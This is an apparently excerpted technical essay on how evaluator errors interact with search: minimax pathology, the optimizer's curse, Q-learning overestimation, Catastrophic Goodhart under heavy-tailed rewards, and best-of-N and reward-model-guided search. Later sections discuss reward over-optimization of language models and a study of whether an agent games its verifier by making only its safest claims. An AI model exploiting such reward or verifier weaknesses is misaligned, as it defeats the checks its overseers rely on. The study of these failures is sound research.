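For a won position with one winning move, minimax makes a mistake if the evaluator mislabels the position after that move and correctly labels the other. If both moves win, it has to mislabel both. So

new w = 0.764 × l(1 − w) + 0.236 × l².

If both error rates start at 5%, one level changes the rate on lost positions (l) to 9.8% and the rate on won positions (w) to 3.7%. The rate on lost positions nearly doubles because two labels must be right. The rate on won positions falls, but not enough to offset that increase, because most won positions depend on a single move. A second level gives l = 7.2% and w = 7.4%. When errors are rare, two levels multiply them by about 2 × 0.764 = 1.53.

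Suppose the program must choose between a winning move and a losing one, and picks at random if both get the same label. It chooses correctly with probability 1 − (w + l)/2.

| Extra levels searched | Won positions labelled lost | Lost positions labelled won | Chance of choosing the winning move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0% | 5.0% | 95.0% |
| 2 | 7.4% | 7.2% | 92.7% |
| 4 | 10.8% | 10.2% | 89.5% |
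| 6 | 15.5% | 13.9% | 85.3% |
| 8 | 21.7% | 18.0% | 80.2% |
| 10 | 29.6% | 21.7% | 74.3% |

A program that searches ten extra levels examines about a thousand times as many leaves and makes five times as many mistakes. It would make none if it searched to the end of the game, so searching deeper must eventually reduce its mistakes. In a large game, the program may never search deep enough for that to happen.

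### Why chess programs gain from depth anyway

The calculation assumes that the evaluator is equally accurate at every depth, that neighbouring positions are unrelated, and that scores have only two values. None of these assumptions holds in chess. In practice, searching larger trees produces better play, though Schmid notes that nothing guarantees this.

The effect of searching deeper probably depends most on how neighbouring positions are related. A player who is a rook ahead usually has many winning moves, so a wrong label on one of them rarely affects the result. In the two-move game, every two levels of search multiply a small error rate by about 2r, where r is the share of won positions with only one winning move. The error rate therefore grows if r is above one half and shrinks if r is below it. With r = 0.2, two levels of search would cut it by more than half.

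Nguyen and Ramanujan (2022), in *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, describe earlier artificial games, by Nau and by Scheucher and Kaindl, in which each move has a number and the sum along the path decides the result. Positions with a common history therefore tend to have similar values. This was enough to eliminate lookahead pathology, where searching deeper leads to worse decisions, in minimax search.

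Pearl's explanation was that real games often end early. A search that reaches checkmate gets an exact value, and deeper searches reach more of these positions, so their leaf scores are more accurate on average. In the two-move game, leaf errors would have to fall by about a third with every two levels just to offset their growth as the search passes scores up the tree.

*A Cure for Pathological Behavior in Games that Use Minimax* (Abramson, 1985) tested this with a game called board splitting. The board is a large square grid of randomly placed ones and zeros. One player divides it vertically and keeps one part, then the other divides that part horizontally and keeps one part, and they alternate until a single square remains. The horizontal player wins if that square contains a one. With two parts at each division and 38.2% ones, this is the game used in the previous calculation.

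The usual evaluator for board splitting counts the remaining ones. It is fairly accurate, but it often misses positions where one side can already force a win. For example, a complete row of ones guarantees a win for the horizontal player, who can always keep the half that contains it. Abramson wrote a second evaluator that recognized complete rows of ones, complete columns of zeros and main diagonals of ones, and otherwise counted the ones. He then played 100 random games at each lookahead depth, with one player looking ahead and the other seeing only the immediate moves.

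On the larger boards, deeper search with the counting evaluator sometimes won fewer games. The second evaluator showed no decline in any of those cases. Even on a smaller board, where deeper search didn't reduce wins with either evaluator, a player searching 10 levels deep in a 12-level game won 66 of 100 games with the counting evaluator and 90 with the other. That comparison somewhat overstates the second evaluator's advantage, because its patterns favour the horizontal player, who was the one looking ahead. The absence of a decline on the larger boards is better evidence. It also shows that a game doesn't have to end early to avoid the decline, as long as the evaluator can detect when the result is settled.

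Fine-grained scores help because they record how clear a win is, which a label of "won" leaves out. If the evaluator gives one move 0.9 and another 0.6, an error of 0.1 in each leaves them in the right order. Nau and colleagues compared the explanations in 2010 and, according to Nguyen and Ramanujan, found the pathology most pronounced in games with many moves per position, little similarity between neighbouring positions and coarse scores. It occurred in some parts of chess and in some variants of the board game Kalah, but was not widespread in real games.

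### Monte Carlo tree search

These studies concern minimax, where a single wrong leaf can change the value of the root. Monte Carlo tree search averages the scores of many positions instead, which might be expected to cancel out errors. Nguyen and Ramanujan tested whether it does, using UCT, the most common version of the method. In each simulation, UCT walks down its tree from the current position, adds one new position, scores it, and updates the average for every move on the path. On the way down it follows the move with the highest value of

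average score + c√(ln n/m),

where n is the number of visits to the position and m the number of visits to the move. The second term favours moves that the search has seldom tried, and the constant c sets how strongly. When the budget runs out, the program plays the move with the highest average.

They designed a family of games with an adjustable difficulty r, called the critical rate. In each won position, one randomly chosen move preserves the win, and each other move loses it with probability r. At r = 0 every move from a won position preserves the win, and at r = 1 only one does. With two moves per position, r is the same quantity as in the calculation above, so the independent tree at its stable win rate has a critical rate of 0.764.

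To make the evaluator realistic, Nguyen and Ramanujan collected the scores Stockfish gave, without searching, to about 100,000 chess positions from each of two kinds of play. They grouped the scores by whether a search 20 moves deep, counting each side's moves separately, judged the position won or lost. They then gave each position in the artificial games a random score from the appropriate group. For each setting, they generated 500 games up to 50 moves long and ran UCT with budgets from 10 to 100,000 simulations, always starting from a won position. They compared the share of correct first moves at each budget with the share at 10 simulations.

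At a critical rate of 1.0, more search made UCT less accurate regardless of the number of moves per position, the source of the scores or the value of c. At 0.9 the effect was weaker, and was clearest with many moves per position and a large c. At 0.5 it almost disappeared. Deeper search also made minimax with alpha-beta pruning less accurate in these games, particularly at critical rates of 0.7 and above. All the scores were fine-grained, so fine-grained scores alone do not prevent the problem.

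In the older artificial games with independent leaf values, UCT showed almost no pathology. Those games had to be small, because a program must store the whole tree to know which positions are won.

Nguyen and Ramanujan also proved that pathology can occur even with a perfect evaluator. The theorem applies when the critical rate is 1 and c is at least √(N³/(2 ln N)) for a budget of N. A c this large makes the exploration term outweigh any difference in average scores, so the search fills the tree one level at a time.

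When each position in such a game has two moves, the positions that are good for the program can be counted at each depth below a winning first move and a losing one. A perfect evaluator scores the positions immediately after these moves 1 and 0. One level further down, both positions under the winning move are good for the program, compared with one of the two under the losing move. Three levels down, the counts are six of eight and five of eight. Ten levels down, they are 342 and 341 of 1,024.

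The winning move is ahead by exactly one position at every level, while the number of positions doubles from one level to the next. The averages therefore become almost equal, and the order in which the search fills an unfinished level can decide which is higher. Every score is correct, and the loss comes entirely from averaging the scores over all possible continuations, when a good player would choose only one of them.

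The theorem requires a very large c, at least about 8,500 for a budget of 1,000 when scores lie between 0 and 1. Pathology appeared in the experiments at much lower values, including in some runs with perfect scores, although those still needed strong exploration. Raising c is a common remedy when UCT settles on a bad move too early, but these results suggest that it can also cause pathology. UCT converges to the best move if the search continues without limit, but it can still get worse as the budget grows within a practical range. Nguyen and Ramanujan recommend plotting accuracy against budget for each application before relying on more search.

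### How close is chess to these games?

Nguyen and Ramanujan estimated critical rates in chess by checking how many moves changed the sign of a deep Stockfish score. In about 40 to 50% of the positions they sampled, the rate was above 0.9, within the range where the artificial games were pathological. By 36 moves into the game, counting both players' moves, most positions had a rate either below 0.1 or above 0.9.

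This probably overstates the resemblance. The method has no category for draws, so in a drawn position a move that changes the score from +0.05 to −0.05 counts as turning a win into a loss. The artificial games also keep the same critical rate throughout, whereas a chess game can go from a position with one good move to one where nearly every move wins. Each position's score in the artificial games is sampled independently, while Stockfish gives similar scores to positions with similar material and structure. Each of these differences makes the artificial games less forgiving than chess.

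Using Stockfish to decide which positions are won is also somewhat circular, because a deep search may repeat the mistakes of the evaluator it relies on. Nguyen and Ramanujan ran Stockfish without endgame tablebases, and they acknowledge that a deep search is an imperfect substitute for the true result.

For positions with few enough pieces, tablebases give the true result. An experimenter could turn off an engine's tablebase access, search each position to several depths, and count how often the engine mistakes wins for non-wins and non-wins for wins at each depth. These are the two error rates in the earlier table, with draws as an added category. If both fell as depth increased, the engine would be free of pathology in those endings. The result might not carry over to the middlegame, where a search of the same depth finds fewer checkmates and other settled positions because they are further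 away.

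## Why does choosing the highest estimate favour overestimated options?

Even if an evaluator's errors on each option average zero, the option with the highest estimate will tend to be overestimated. An option can rank first because it is good or because its error happens to be large and positive, so the top-ranked option's error is positive on average.

Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. In their simplest example, three options all have a true value of 0, and each estimate has an independent normal error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, rising to 1.54 with ten options. They call the gap between the winning option's estimated and true values the disappointment.

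Disappointment is not the same as regret. In this example every option is equally good, so the regret is zero no matter which one wins. If the three true values are −1, 0 and 1 instead, the best option wins 73% of the time and the average disappointment is 0.54. (The original paper gave 0.22. Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, traced the mistake to their simulation.)

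Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a two-line proof that the average disappointment is never negative. Let â be the option with the highest estimate and b the option with the highest true value. Then V(â) ≥ V(b) and X(â) ≤ X(b), so

V(â) − X(â) ≥ V(b) − X(b).

The errors don't affect which option is b, so the right-hand side is the error on a fixed option and averages zero. The left-hand side therefore averages at least zero.

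The effect is weaker when the errors are positively correlated. If a company compares several ways to develop the same oil field, a wrong figure for the amount of oil affects the estimate for every plan. An error that raises all the estimates equally doesn't change which plan has the highest estimate.

### One hundred options

Now suppose the true values of 100 options vary. Each true value X is drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and each estimate V is X plus an independent normal error with the same mean and variance.

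The best option in the sample has an average true value of 2.51, because that is the average maximum of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution. V has variance 2 and standard deviation 1.41, so the highest estimate averages 1.41 × 2.51 = 3.55. X and the error have the same distribution, so on average each accounts for half of any given V. The chosen option's true value therefore averages 1.77. The average disappointment is 1.77 and the average regret is 0.73.

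| Options, N | Winner's estimate | Winner's true value | Best true value in the sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 3.85 |

In this model, a larger search always finds a better option, but it also overestimates that option's value by more. The option's true value stays at 71% of the best available.

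When the variances differ, X supplies a share of V equal to

variance of X / (variance of X + variance of the error).

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) applies the same kind of formula to systems that repeatedly propose changes to themselves and keep the one with the largest measured gain. It also shows how an acceptance test can make the bias worse. Suppose a change truly lowers performance by e, the measurement error has a standard deviation of e, and the system accepts the change only if the measured gain is positive. The error averages zero over all measurements but 1.53e over the accepted ones, so an accepted change appears, on average, to be a gain of about half of e when it is really a loss of e.

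### Learning from overestimates

In reinforcement learning, the overestimates can become training data. Q-learning is a method that learns a value for each action in each state from experience. After each action, it moves the value toward

payoff + γ × (highest estimated value in the next state),

where γ is the discount factor. Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, pointed out that the maximum in this formula turns errors that average zero into errors that average more than zero. If n actions have equal true value and each estimate has an independent error spread evenly between −ε and ε, the maximum is too high by an average of

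c = ε(n − 1)/(n + 1).

With five actions and ε = 0.1, c is 0.067. This error is small, but the next update uses the inflated value as a target, so the error can spread backwards from state to state. If a task gives a reward of 1 only on reaching a goal, the value should shrink by a factor of γ with each step away from the goal. But if every update adds c before discounting, a value of 1 becomes γ(1 + c) one step earlier, which is more than 1 when γ is above 1/(1 + c), or 0.9375 here. States further from the goal then have higher values than nearer ones, so the values no longer guide the program towards the goal.

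Thrun and Schwartz tested this on a simulated robot that had to reach a goal around an obstacle. With their best learning method, training failed completely at discount factors of 0.98 and above. With one of the less successful methods, learned values often exceeded their targets by 10 or more, although the largest possible reward was 1. Thrun and Schwartz expected the bias to be smaller in games, where a position usually has few good moves and so fewer near-ties in which errors could change the choice of move.

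In *Double Q-learning*, Van Hasselt (2010) proposed keeping two sets of estimates, one to pick the action and the other to value it. An error that helped an action get picked then doesn't affect the value the other set gives it. The method can underestimate values instead. In a one-off search, rescoring the winner with an independent evaluator similarly gives a less inflated score, but it doesn't change which option won.

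### When errors have heavy tails

In the Gaussian case the winner keeps getting better, but this depends on how often very large errors occur. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential.

Suppose an option has an estimate of 10, and true values follow a standard normal distribution. If the errors do too, a true value of 5 with an error of 5 is tens of billions of times as likely as a true value of 0 with an error of 10, because two moderately rare events are together much more likely than one extremely rare event. Now suppose the errors instead follow Student's t distribution with two degrees of freedom, which is heavy-tailed, with a density that falls roughly as the inverse cube of the distance from zero. An error of 10 is then only about seven times rarer than an error of 5, so a true value of 0 with an error of 10 is over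 30,000 times as likely as a true value of 5 with an error of 5.

With these errors, the highest of 200 estimates is typically around 10, and the true value of the option chosen averages about 0.3. With 20,000 options, the highest estimate is around 100, and the true value averages about 0.03. An option picked at random averages 0, so the larger search does only slightly better than a random pick.

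Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved the general result in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. They assumed that the error is independent of X and heavy-tailed in a slightly stronger sense, and that the tail of X is sufficiently lighter. Under these assumptions, the average true value of the options with V ≥ t approaches the average over all options as the threshold t rises. If instead the error's tail is light enough and X has no upper limit, the average true value grows without limit.

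Kwa and colleagues were mainly concerned with training language models. Developers often train a model to score highly on a learned reward, with a penalty based on KL divergence to keep its output distribution close to the original model's. Kwa and colleagues proved that this penalty may fail when the reward is heavy-tailed. If a model produces an output with reward t with probability 10/t, that output adds about 10 to the average reward. As t grows, the output becomes so rare that the KL divergence shrinks toward zero. The same holds for any number in place of 10, so the average reward can become arbitrarily large while the outputs are almost always the same as before.

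Two open reward models showed little sign of heavy tails when tested. Their scores for sampled text mostly looked roughly normally distributed, though one set was ambiguous. A program that searched for high-scoring text raised one model's score only from an average of 0.33 to 2.24. Better optimization methods might find more extreme scores.

### Larger errors on worse options

Even when errors are light-tailed, more search may not help, because the errors may also depend on the true value. Gao and colleagues found in 2023 that optimizing hard against a learned reward eventually lowers the true reward. Kwa and colleagues suspect that this happens because the errors depend on the true reward, since the reward models they tested appeared to be light-tailed.

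Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the options' true values are normally distributed with variance 1. The evaluator is exact for true values above 1 or below −1, and has a normal error with variance 4 for those in between. Its errors average zero at every true value, but the options with the highest estimates are nearly all mediocre ones with large positive errors. Among 100 options, the winner's true value averages about 0.3, compared with 2.5 for the best option. As the search grows, the winner's average true value tends to 1, the top of the range where the evaluator makes errors, and not to 0 as the paper states. Even unlimited search therefore cannot raise that average above 1.

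*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) works out a similar case for answers that are either correct or wrong. Suppose the scores of correct answers have mean μ_c and standard deviation σ_c, the scores of wrong answers have mean μ_w and standard deviation σ_w, and both are normal. If correct answers score higher on average but wrong answers have the wider spread, accuracy first rises with N and then falls. The highest wrong score catches up with the highest correct one at roughly

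N = exp[(μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)].

If the means differ by 1 and the standard deviations are 1 and 1.5, that happens at about 7 samples. If the larger standard deviation is 1.25 instead, it takes about 3,000. A small difference in how consistently the evaluator scores wrong answers can determine whether a search of ordinary size reaches that point.

### The exception

The optimizer's curse disappears if the estimate V(a) of every option a equals E[X(a) | K], the expected true value of a given all the information K that the search has.

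The search picks â using only K, so once K is known, â is a fixed option and E[X(â) | K] = V(â). The winner's average true value equals its estimate, and the expected disappointment is zero. Now take any other rule that uses the same information, and let b be the option it picks. Then

E[X(b) | K] = V(b) ≤ V(â) = E[X(â) | K],

so no such rule does better on average.

This condition differs from the usual meaning of "unbiased", which is that among options with the same true value, the estimates average to that value. The exception requires instead that among cases with the same information, the true values average to the estimate. In the example with 100 options, the search can meet this condition by halving every estimate. The winner's estimate then averages 1.77, as does its true value. The regret is still 0.73, because halving every estimate doesn't change their order.

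The correction can change the order of the options when some estimates are more reliable than others. Suppose one option has an estimate of 3 with an error variance of 1, and another has an estimate of 2 with an error variance of 0.25. Their expected true values are 3/2 = 1.5 and 2/1.25 = 1.6, so the second option is better. Smith and Winkler recommended this kind of adjustment, which combines each estimate with a prior distribution for the true values.

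V must take all of K into account, including the estimates for other options. Suppose the 100 options are near-copies with the same unknown true value, and the evaluator makes an independent error on each. Halving is still right for each option considered alone, but the winner's halved estimate averages 1.25, while its true value averages 0. Averaging all 100 estimates would have given the common value almost exactly.

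The prior must also be right, and Ben-Haim asks where the necessary probability distributions would come from. If the search uses a variance of 1 for X when the real variance is 0.25, it will halve estimates that it should divide by five. The winner among 100 options then has, on average, a corrected estimate of 1.40 and a true value of 0.56. The corrected estimate is still too high, even though under the assumed prior it would be right on average.

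### Why learned evaluators miss the condition

Training a network to minimize squared error pushes its output, V, toward an expected value. In the ideal case, V is the average of X over the training options that the network can't tell apart. For options drawn from the training distribution, this comes close to meeting the condition for the exception.

A search returns the option with the highest score, and that option may be rare or absent in the training data. Suppose a network overrates one option in 10,000 by 10 points and is otherwise exact. This adds only 0.01 to its mean squared error, which a developer might never notice. A search over 10,000 options from the same distribution has a 63% chance of drawing at least one overrated option. If it does, and 10 points is more than the spread of the true values, it will choose an overrated option. The trained Atari programs of Hallak and colleagues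 also rarely reached the overestimated states that misled them.

*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) describes a case where the usual safeguards fail. A linear model predicts an outcome from a treatment level between 0 and 1, using data from randomly assigned treatments. The best level is slightly below 1, but the model's prediction is highest at 1, where the true outcome is zero. If the best level is 0.9, the prediction at 1 is too high by 95% of the best possible outcome. The model is accurate and calibrated over the data as a whole, and testing it on held-out data of the same kind would not reveal the problem, because almost none of those data have a treatment level of 1.

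A more relevant test uses the options that would win. *Whether or Where?* (2026) proposes an audit that compares score ranks with true outcomes at the top of a fixed pool of candidates. This requires finding the true outcomes, which is often the work that the evaluator was meant to avoid.

### Search guided by scores for each step

A search over a language model's reasoning may choose between options by their estimated value many times before it reaches an answer. The model proposes several next steps, a process reward model scores the resulting partial solutions, and the search keeps the highest-scoring and repeats. *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide* (Joo and Klabjan, 2026) analyses how errors in the scores affect this process.

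They call a partial solution viable if some continuation reaches the correct answer. They assume that each score is the sum of the true value, a bounded bias, and independent normal noise with standard deviation σ. The bound on the bias and σ may shrink as the solution gets longer, but neither may grow, since the outcome becomes easier to judge near the end.

Suppose the search keeps only the highest-scoring candidate, from m viable and k non-viable ones. Let Γ be the largest lead that any viable candidate has over any non-viable one before the noise. Joo and Klabjan's first theorem states that the probability of keeping a non-viable candidate is at least

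Φ(λ/σ)^m × [1 − Φ((Γ + λ)/σ)^k]

for any cutoff λ, where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The first factor is the probability that the noise on every viable candidate stays below λ. The second is the probability that the noise on at least one non-viable candidate exceeds Γ + λ. If both happen, that candidate outscores every viable one.

With 16 candidates, σ = 1 and Γ = 1, the best choice of λ gives a bound of 14% if four candidates are viable and 49% if only one is. A weak generator therefore raises the bound in two ways, because fewer viable candidates could score highly and more non-viable ones could do so by chance. Drawing more candidates raises the chance that at least one is viable, but also the chance of a large error.

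These risks accumulate with depth, even if the noise at each step stays the same. If each step has at least a 5% chance of losing the last viable candidate, a 20-step solution survives with probability at most 0.95^20, or about 36%. This assumes that the loss is permanent, which is somewhat strict, because a language model can often notice a mistake and go back. By Joo and Klabjan's definition, a partial solution that the model could still rescue is viable.

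Keeping more candidates helps, because a search with beam width w loses every viable candidate only if at least w non-viable ones outscore them all. In the example with four viable candidates, a width of 4 lowers the bound from 14% to less than 1%. But this calculation assumes that the noise is independent. If the reward model overrates one mistaken idea, it will probably overrate several versions of it, and these can fill the beam.

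Joo and Klabjan's selection rule addresses these shared errors. It chooses the set of candidates with the highest value of

total score − B × √(sum of similarities),

where the sum runs over all ordered pairs in the set, including each candidate with itself. Similarity lies between 0 and 1 and comes from the reward model's internal representations. If the errors vary smoothly with similarity, and B correctly limits their size, the subtracted term is the largest possible error in the set's total score. The rule therefore maximizes the worst case. With B = 1, two near-copies that score 0.9 each get 1.8 − 2 = −0.2. Two unrelated candidates that score 0.9 and 0.7 get 1.6 − 1.41 = 0.19, so the rule prefers them. In practice B is an estimate based on how much the scores vary within a solution, so the guarantee is only approximate.

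Joo and Klabjan tested the rule on four mathematics benchmarks with two small language models and budgets of 16 and 64 candidates. They report an average relative improvement of 17–35% over ordinary step-level beam search, with 0.27% more running time at the smaller budget. The accuracies they list give lower figures. Averaged over the four benchmarks, accuracy rises by 1.3 to 4 percentage points, a relative gain of 3% to 28% depending on the model and budget. Much of this gain comes from a competition set with only 30 problems, where one model's accuracy rose from 4.4% to 8.9%.

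A test with added noise supports the proposed mechanism more directly. With normal noise (standard deviation 1) added to the scores, ordinary beam search lost 12.7% of its accuracy and the robust rule lost 1.4%, although the test used only 100 problems.

### How much search is too much?

Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, derived a limit on the useful number of candidates. They assume one correct candidate among n, a gap of Δ between its true value and that of the others, and normal noise with standard deviation σ on every score. The highest wrong score gains about σ√(2 ln(n − 1)) from selection, which exceeds Δ once n is greater than

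1 + exp(Δ²/(2σ²)).

For Δ = σ the limit is between 2 and 3 candidates, and for Δ = 3σ it is about 91. Reducing the noise is therefore much more effective than widening the search.

The limit is pessimistic because every candidate added to the pool is wrong. If correct candidates kept appearing at a constant rate and the noise were equally large for all candidates, a higher winning score would always be better evidence of a correct answer, and accuracy would rise with n. Search can do worse than a single sample only if the evaluator's errors favour wrong candidates in some way.

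That appears to have happened when Dalal and colleagues ran beam search with three language models on 5,975 reasoning questions. When they used each model's own confidence as the score, a beam width of 4 left one model's accuracy unchanged and lowered the others' by 5.4 and 3.9 percentage points compared with a single sample. When they used a trained process reward model instead, all three improved, by 3.4 to 8.9 points.

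Fadeeva, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* that a trained evaluator can also fail when the questions differ from its training data. They increased both the number of partial solutions and the number of next steps proposed for each from 1 to 8, keeping the two numbers equal. Step-scored beam search remained competitive on a mathematics benchmark related to the evaluator's training data. Its accuracy began to fall at about 5 solutions with 5 proposals each on olympiad problems, and at about 3 with 3 on school science questions. Each accuracy curve comes from only 100 questions, so these turning points are approximate.

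The larger comparison used 5 solutions with 5 proposals each. Step-scored beam search averaged 46.0% over five benchmarks, compared with 47.9% for a single sample, even though it generated about 34 times as many tokens. On the science questions, it scored 44.8%, compared with 56.0% for the single sample.

Part of the problem was that the evaluator could give a high score to a step that merely restated the question, since such a step contains no mistake even though it brings the solution no closer. When Fadeeva and colleagues instead used a network trained to predict whether the final answer would be correct, the same kind of beam search averaged 58.7%. Their own method reached 63.1%. It uses both scores to accept or reject proposed steps at random, with better steps more likely to be accepted, and then takes a vote among the final answers.

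### An exploit that search did not find

An evaluator's weakness causes no harm if the search never generates an option that exploits it. *When Can You Trust an Agent's Own Verifier?* (Lee, Kim and Park, 2026) gives the example of a language-model agent that designs machine-learning pipelines and explains its choices. A verifier tests each claim in the explanation by reversing the choice, for example by removing a feature that the agent called important, and measuring how much accuracy drops. The score is the average drop per claim, so the agent could raise it by making only its safest claims.

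The researchers measured search pressure as the verifier's average contribution to the search's total score, divided by the spread in accuracy between pipelines. This ratio was at most 0.089 in their earlier system. They raised it to about 42 on one dataset and 64 on another, and the number of claims did not decline significantly on any of the six datasets.

When Lee and colleagues explained the scoring rule to the agent and told it to make fewer claims, it cut the number by 18 to 35% on four datasets. But in the search experiments, the feedback never included the number of claims, and each run had at most 38 proposals. The researchers therefore attribute the null result largely to the set-up and do not treat it as evidence that the verifier is robust.

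They also let the agent test up to four features with the verifier before submitting each pipeline. On four of the six datasets, the agent then made fewer claims and a larger share of them passed, though most of these changes were within the variation between repeated runs. On a credit-scoring dataset, the share that passed rose from 40% to 50%, while the explanation's score on held-out data fell from 0.034 to 0.016. Special scoring rules for small pipelines may explain part of that fall.

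## How can "nearly the best" be defined relative to the options a search is likely to generate?

A program that draws a few hundred options out of trillions will almost never draw the best one, so it could not maximize its objective even with a perfect evaluator. It can still return an option better than nearly everything else it was likely to draw, which is a more realistic standard and one that a program can sometimes provably meet. Let D be the proposal distribution and D(a) the probability that a single draw produces option a.

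### Rank

The top fraction q of D consists of the highest-ranked options that together have probability q. Each draw lands there with probability q, so N independent draws all miss with probability (1 − q)^N, and at least one lands there with probability

1 − (1 − q)^N.

Drawing 459 options at random gives a 99% chance that at least one is in the top 1%. For the top 0.1%, the same chance requires 4,603 draws. These numbers do not depend on the total number of options, so 459 draws are enough for the top 1% whether there are a thousand options or 10^120.

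In the 1990s Yu-Chi Ho and colleagues used this idea to develop ordinal optimization, a method for tuning simulated systems such as factories. It looks for a design in the top few per cent rather than the single best. It also relies on rough simulations often ranking designs correctly long before they estimate the designs' values accurately.

Best-of-N sampling draws N options and returns the one with the highest estimate V. If any of the draws is in the top 1% under V, the winner is too, so the formula applies exactly to rank under V. The winner may rank lower under the objective X. In the model from the last section, where V is X plus an independent error of equal variance, the winner of 459 draws is in the top 1% under X only about 40% of the time. If V ranked the options in the reverse order of X, the winner of 459 draws would be among the worst 1% under X with 99% probability.

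An option can rank high among those a search is likely to generate and still be poor, because rank doesn't measure how much better one option is than another. If only one draft proof in a million is correct, almost every draft in the top 1% is wrong.

Ranking by score is also unreliable when each score comes from a single noisy trial. Goschin, Weinstein and Littman (2013), in *The Cross-Entropy Method Optimizes for Quantiles*, studied a search that repeatedly scores a sample of solutions and shifts its proposal distribution towards a fixed percentage with the highest scores. They showed that with noisy scores this search optimizes a quantile rather than the average. For example, suppose half the proposals always score 0.6, while the other half score 1 with probability 0.3 and 0 otherwise. The second half average only 0.3, but their successes make up 15% of all trials, so they fill the entire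 top 10%.

### Optimization in bits

Eliezer Yudkowsky turned rank into a measure of how much optimization an outcome reflects. In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), he takes the probability that a random draw would do at least as well, and expresses it in bits:

bits = −log₂(probability that a draw from D is at least as good).

An outcome can be scored in bits as the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability that a random draw is at least as good. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) gives the example of the second-best of eight equally likely outcomes, which scores 2 bits because two of the eight are at least as good. An outcome at the edge of the top 1% scores 6.6 bits. Random sampling needs about 2^b draws on average to match an outcome of b bits, so doubling the budget of a best-of-N search typically adds one bit.

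The score depends on which ranking determines the options that count as "at least as good". In the three-move chess example, the program played A, which had the highest estimate but the lowest true chance of winning. If D gives each move a probability of one third, this choice scores log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits under V and 0 bits under X.

### Distance from the proposal distribution

Bits measure a single choice. To measure how a search chooses in general, let P be the distribution of the options it returns, and compare P with D using the KL divergence:

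KL(P‖D) = Σ P(a) ln[P(a)/D(a)].

This is zero for a program that returns its first draw. It grows as a program concentrates on options that D rarely produces.

For best-of-N, the calculation is short if no two options have the same score and each is very unlikely. Let u be the share of D that scores below a given option. All N draws fall below that option with probability u^N, so best-of-N returns options near that point Nu^(N−1) times as often as D produces them. Averaging the logarithm of this ratio over the options returned gives

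ln N − (N − 1)/N,

which is 3.6 for N = 100 and 5.9 for N = 1,000.

Many papers on language models treated this formula as exact. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that it is only an upper bound. In their example, a model has two equally likely outputs. Even if the search returns the better one every time, the KL divergence is only ln 2, or about 0.69, while the formula grows without limit as N increases. If δ is the probability of the likeliest output, the formula is too high by at most 2N(N − 1)δ, so it is accurate when the draws are unlikely to include repeats. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, extended the upper bound to infinite sets of outputs.

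Beirami and colleagues also show that the win rate, the probability that the winner outranks one fresh draw from D, is at most N/(N + 1). By symmetry, the fresh draw has a 1 in N + 1 chance of being the best of the N + 1 independent draws.

The KL divergence doesn't depend on what the scores mean. For best-of-100, it is 3.6 whether V equals X, reverses X's ranking or assigns each option an arbitrary number.

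An assumption about how X varies under D does give some information. Mroueh proved that if a reward has tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, then its average under P exceeds its average under D by at most

σ√(2 KL(P‖D)).

The same argument applies to X and to −X, so it limits both the gain and the loss. For best-of-100 with σ = 1, the winner's average true value is within 2.69 of the average over D. In the last section's example, it was 1.77 above that average. With a reversed evaluator, it could be well below the average and still within the bound.

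### A price on moving away from the proposals

Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, made the KL divergence part of the definition of a good choice. A decision-maker with limited resources, in their account, chooses P to maximize

expected utility − (1/β) KL(P‖D),

where β measures the resources available. They derive the penalty from three requirements on the cost of narrowing down the possibilities. The cost of reaching an event must depend only on its probability p, add up over successive steps, and be higher for less likely events. Only a positive multiple of −ln p meets all three.

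*Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (Ortega, Braun and colleagues, 2015) connects this quantity to sampling. A program that draws at random until it hits a target of probability p needs 1/p draws on average, so −ln p is the natural logarithm of the expected number of draws. Dividing it by ln 2 gives Yudkowsky's number of bits.

The best P has an exact formula. With U for utility,

P*(a) = D(a) e^(βU(a)) / Z,

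where Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. To check this, take the logarithm of the formula and substitute it into the objective. For any P, the objective then equals

(1/β) ln Z − (1/β) KL(P‖P*).

KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so P* is the unique maximizer. At β = 0, the decision-maker draws from D. In the limit as β goes to infinity, it always picks the option with the highest utility.

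A search has to use V as its utility. Applying the formula to the three moves, again with equal proposal probabilities, gives this:

| β | Chance of playing A, B, C | Average V | Average X | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33%, 33%, 33% | 0.600 | 0.550 | 0 |
| 10 | 68%, 21%, 11% | 0.655 | 0.526 | 0.27 |
| 30 | 97%, 3%, 0.4% | 0.696 | 0.503 | 0.95 |
| No limit | 100%, 0%, 0% | 0.700 | 0.500 | 1.10 |

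Every row is an exact optimum for its value of β, and the program wins less often with each increase in resources.

A program can sample from P* without scoring every option. It draws an option from D, accepts it with probability e^(β(V(a) − V_max)), where V_max is the highest possible estimate, and otherwise draws again. Ortega and colleagues simulated such a search over a million options and found that the number of draws needed grew roughly in proportion to β. A billion options with the same spread of values would have required the same number of draws.

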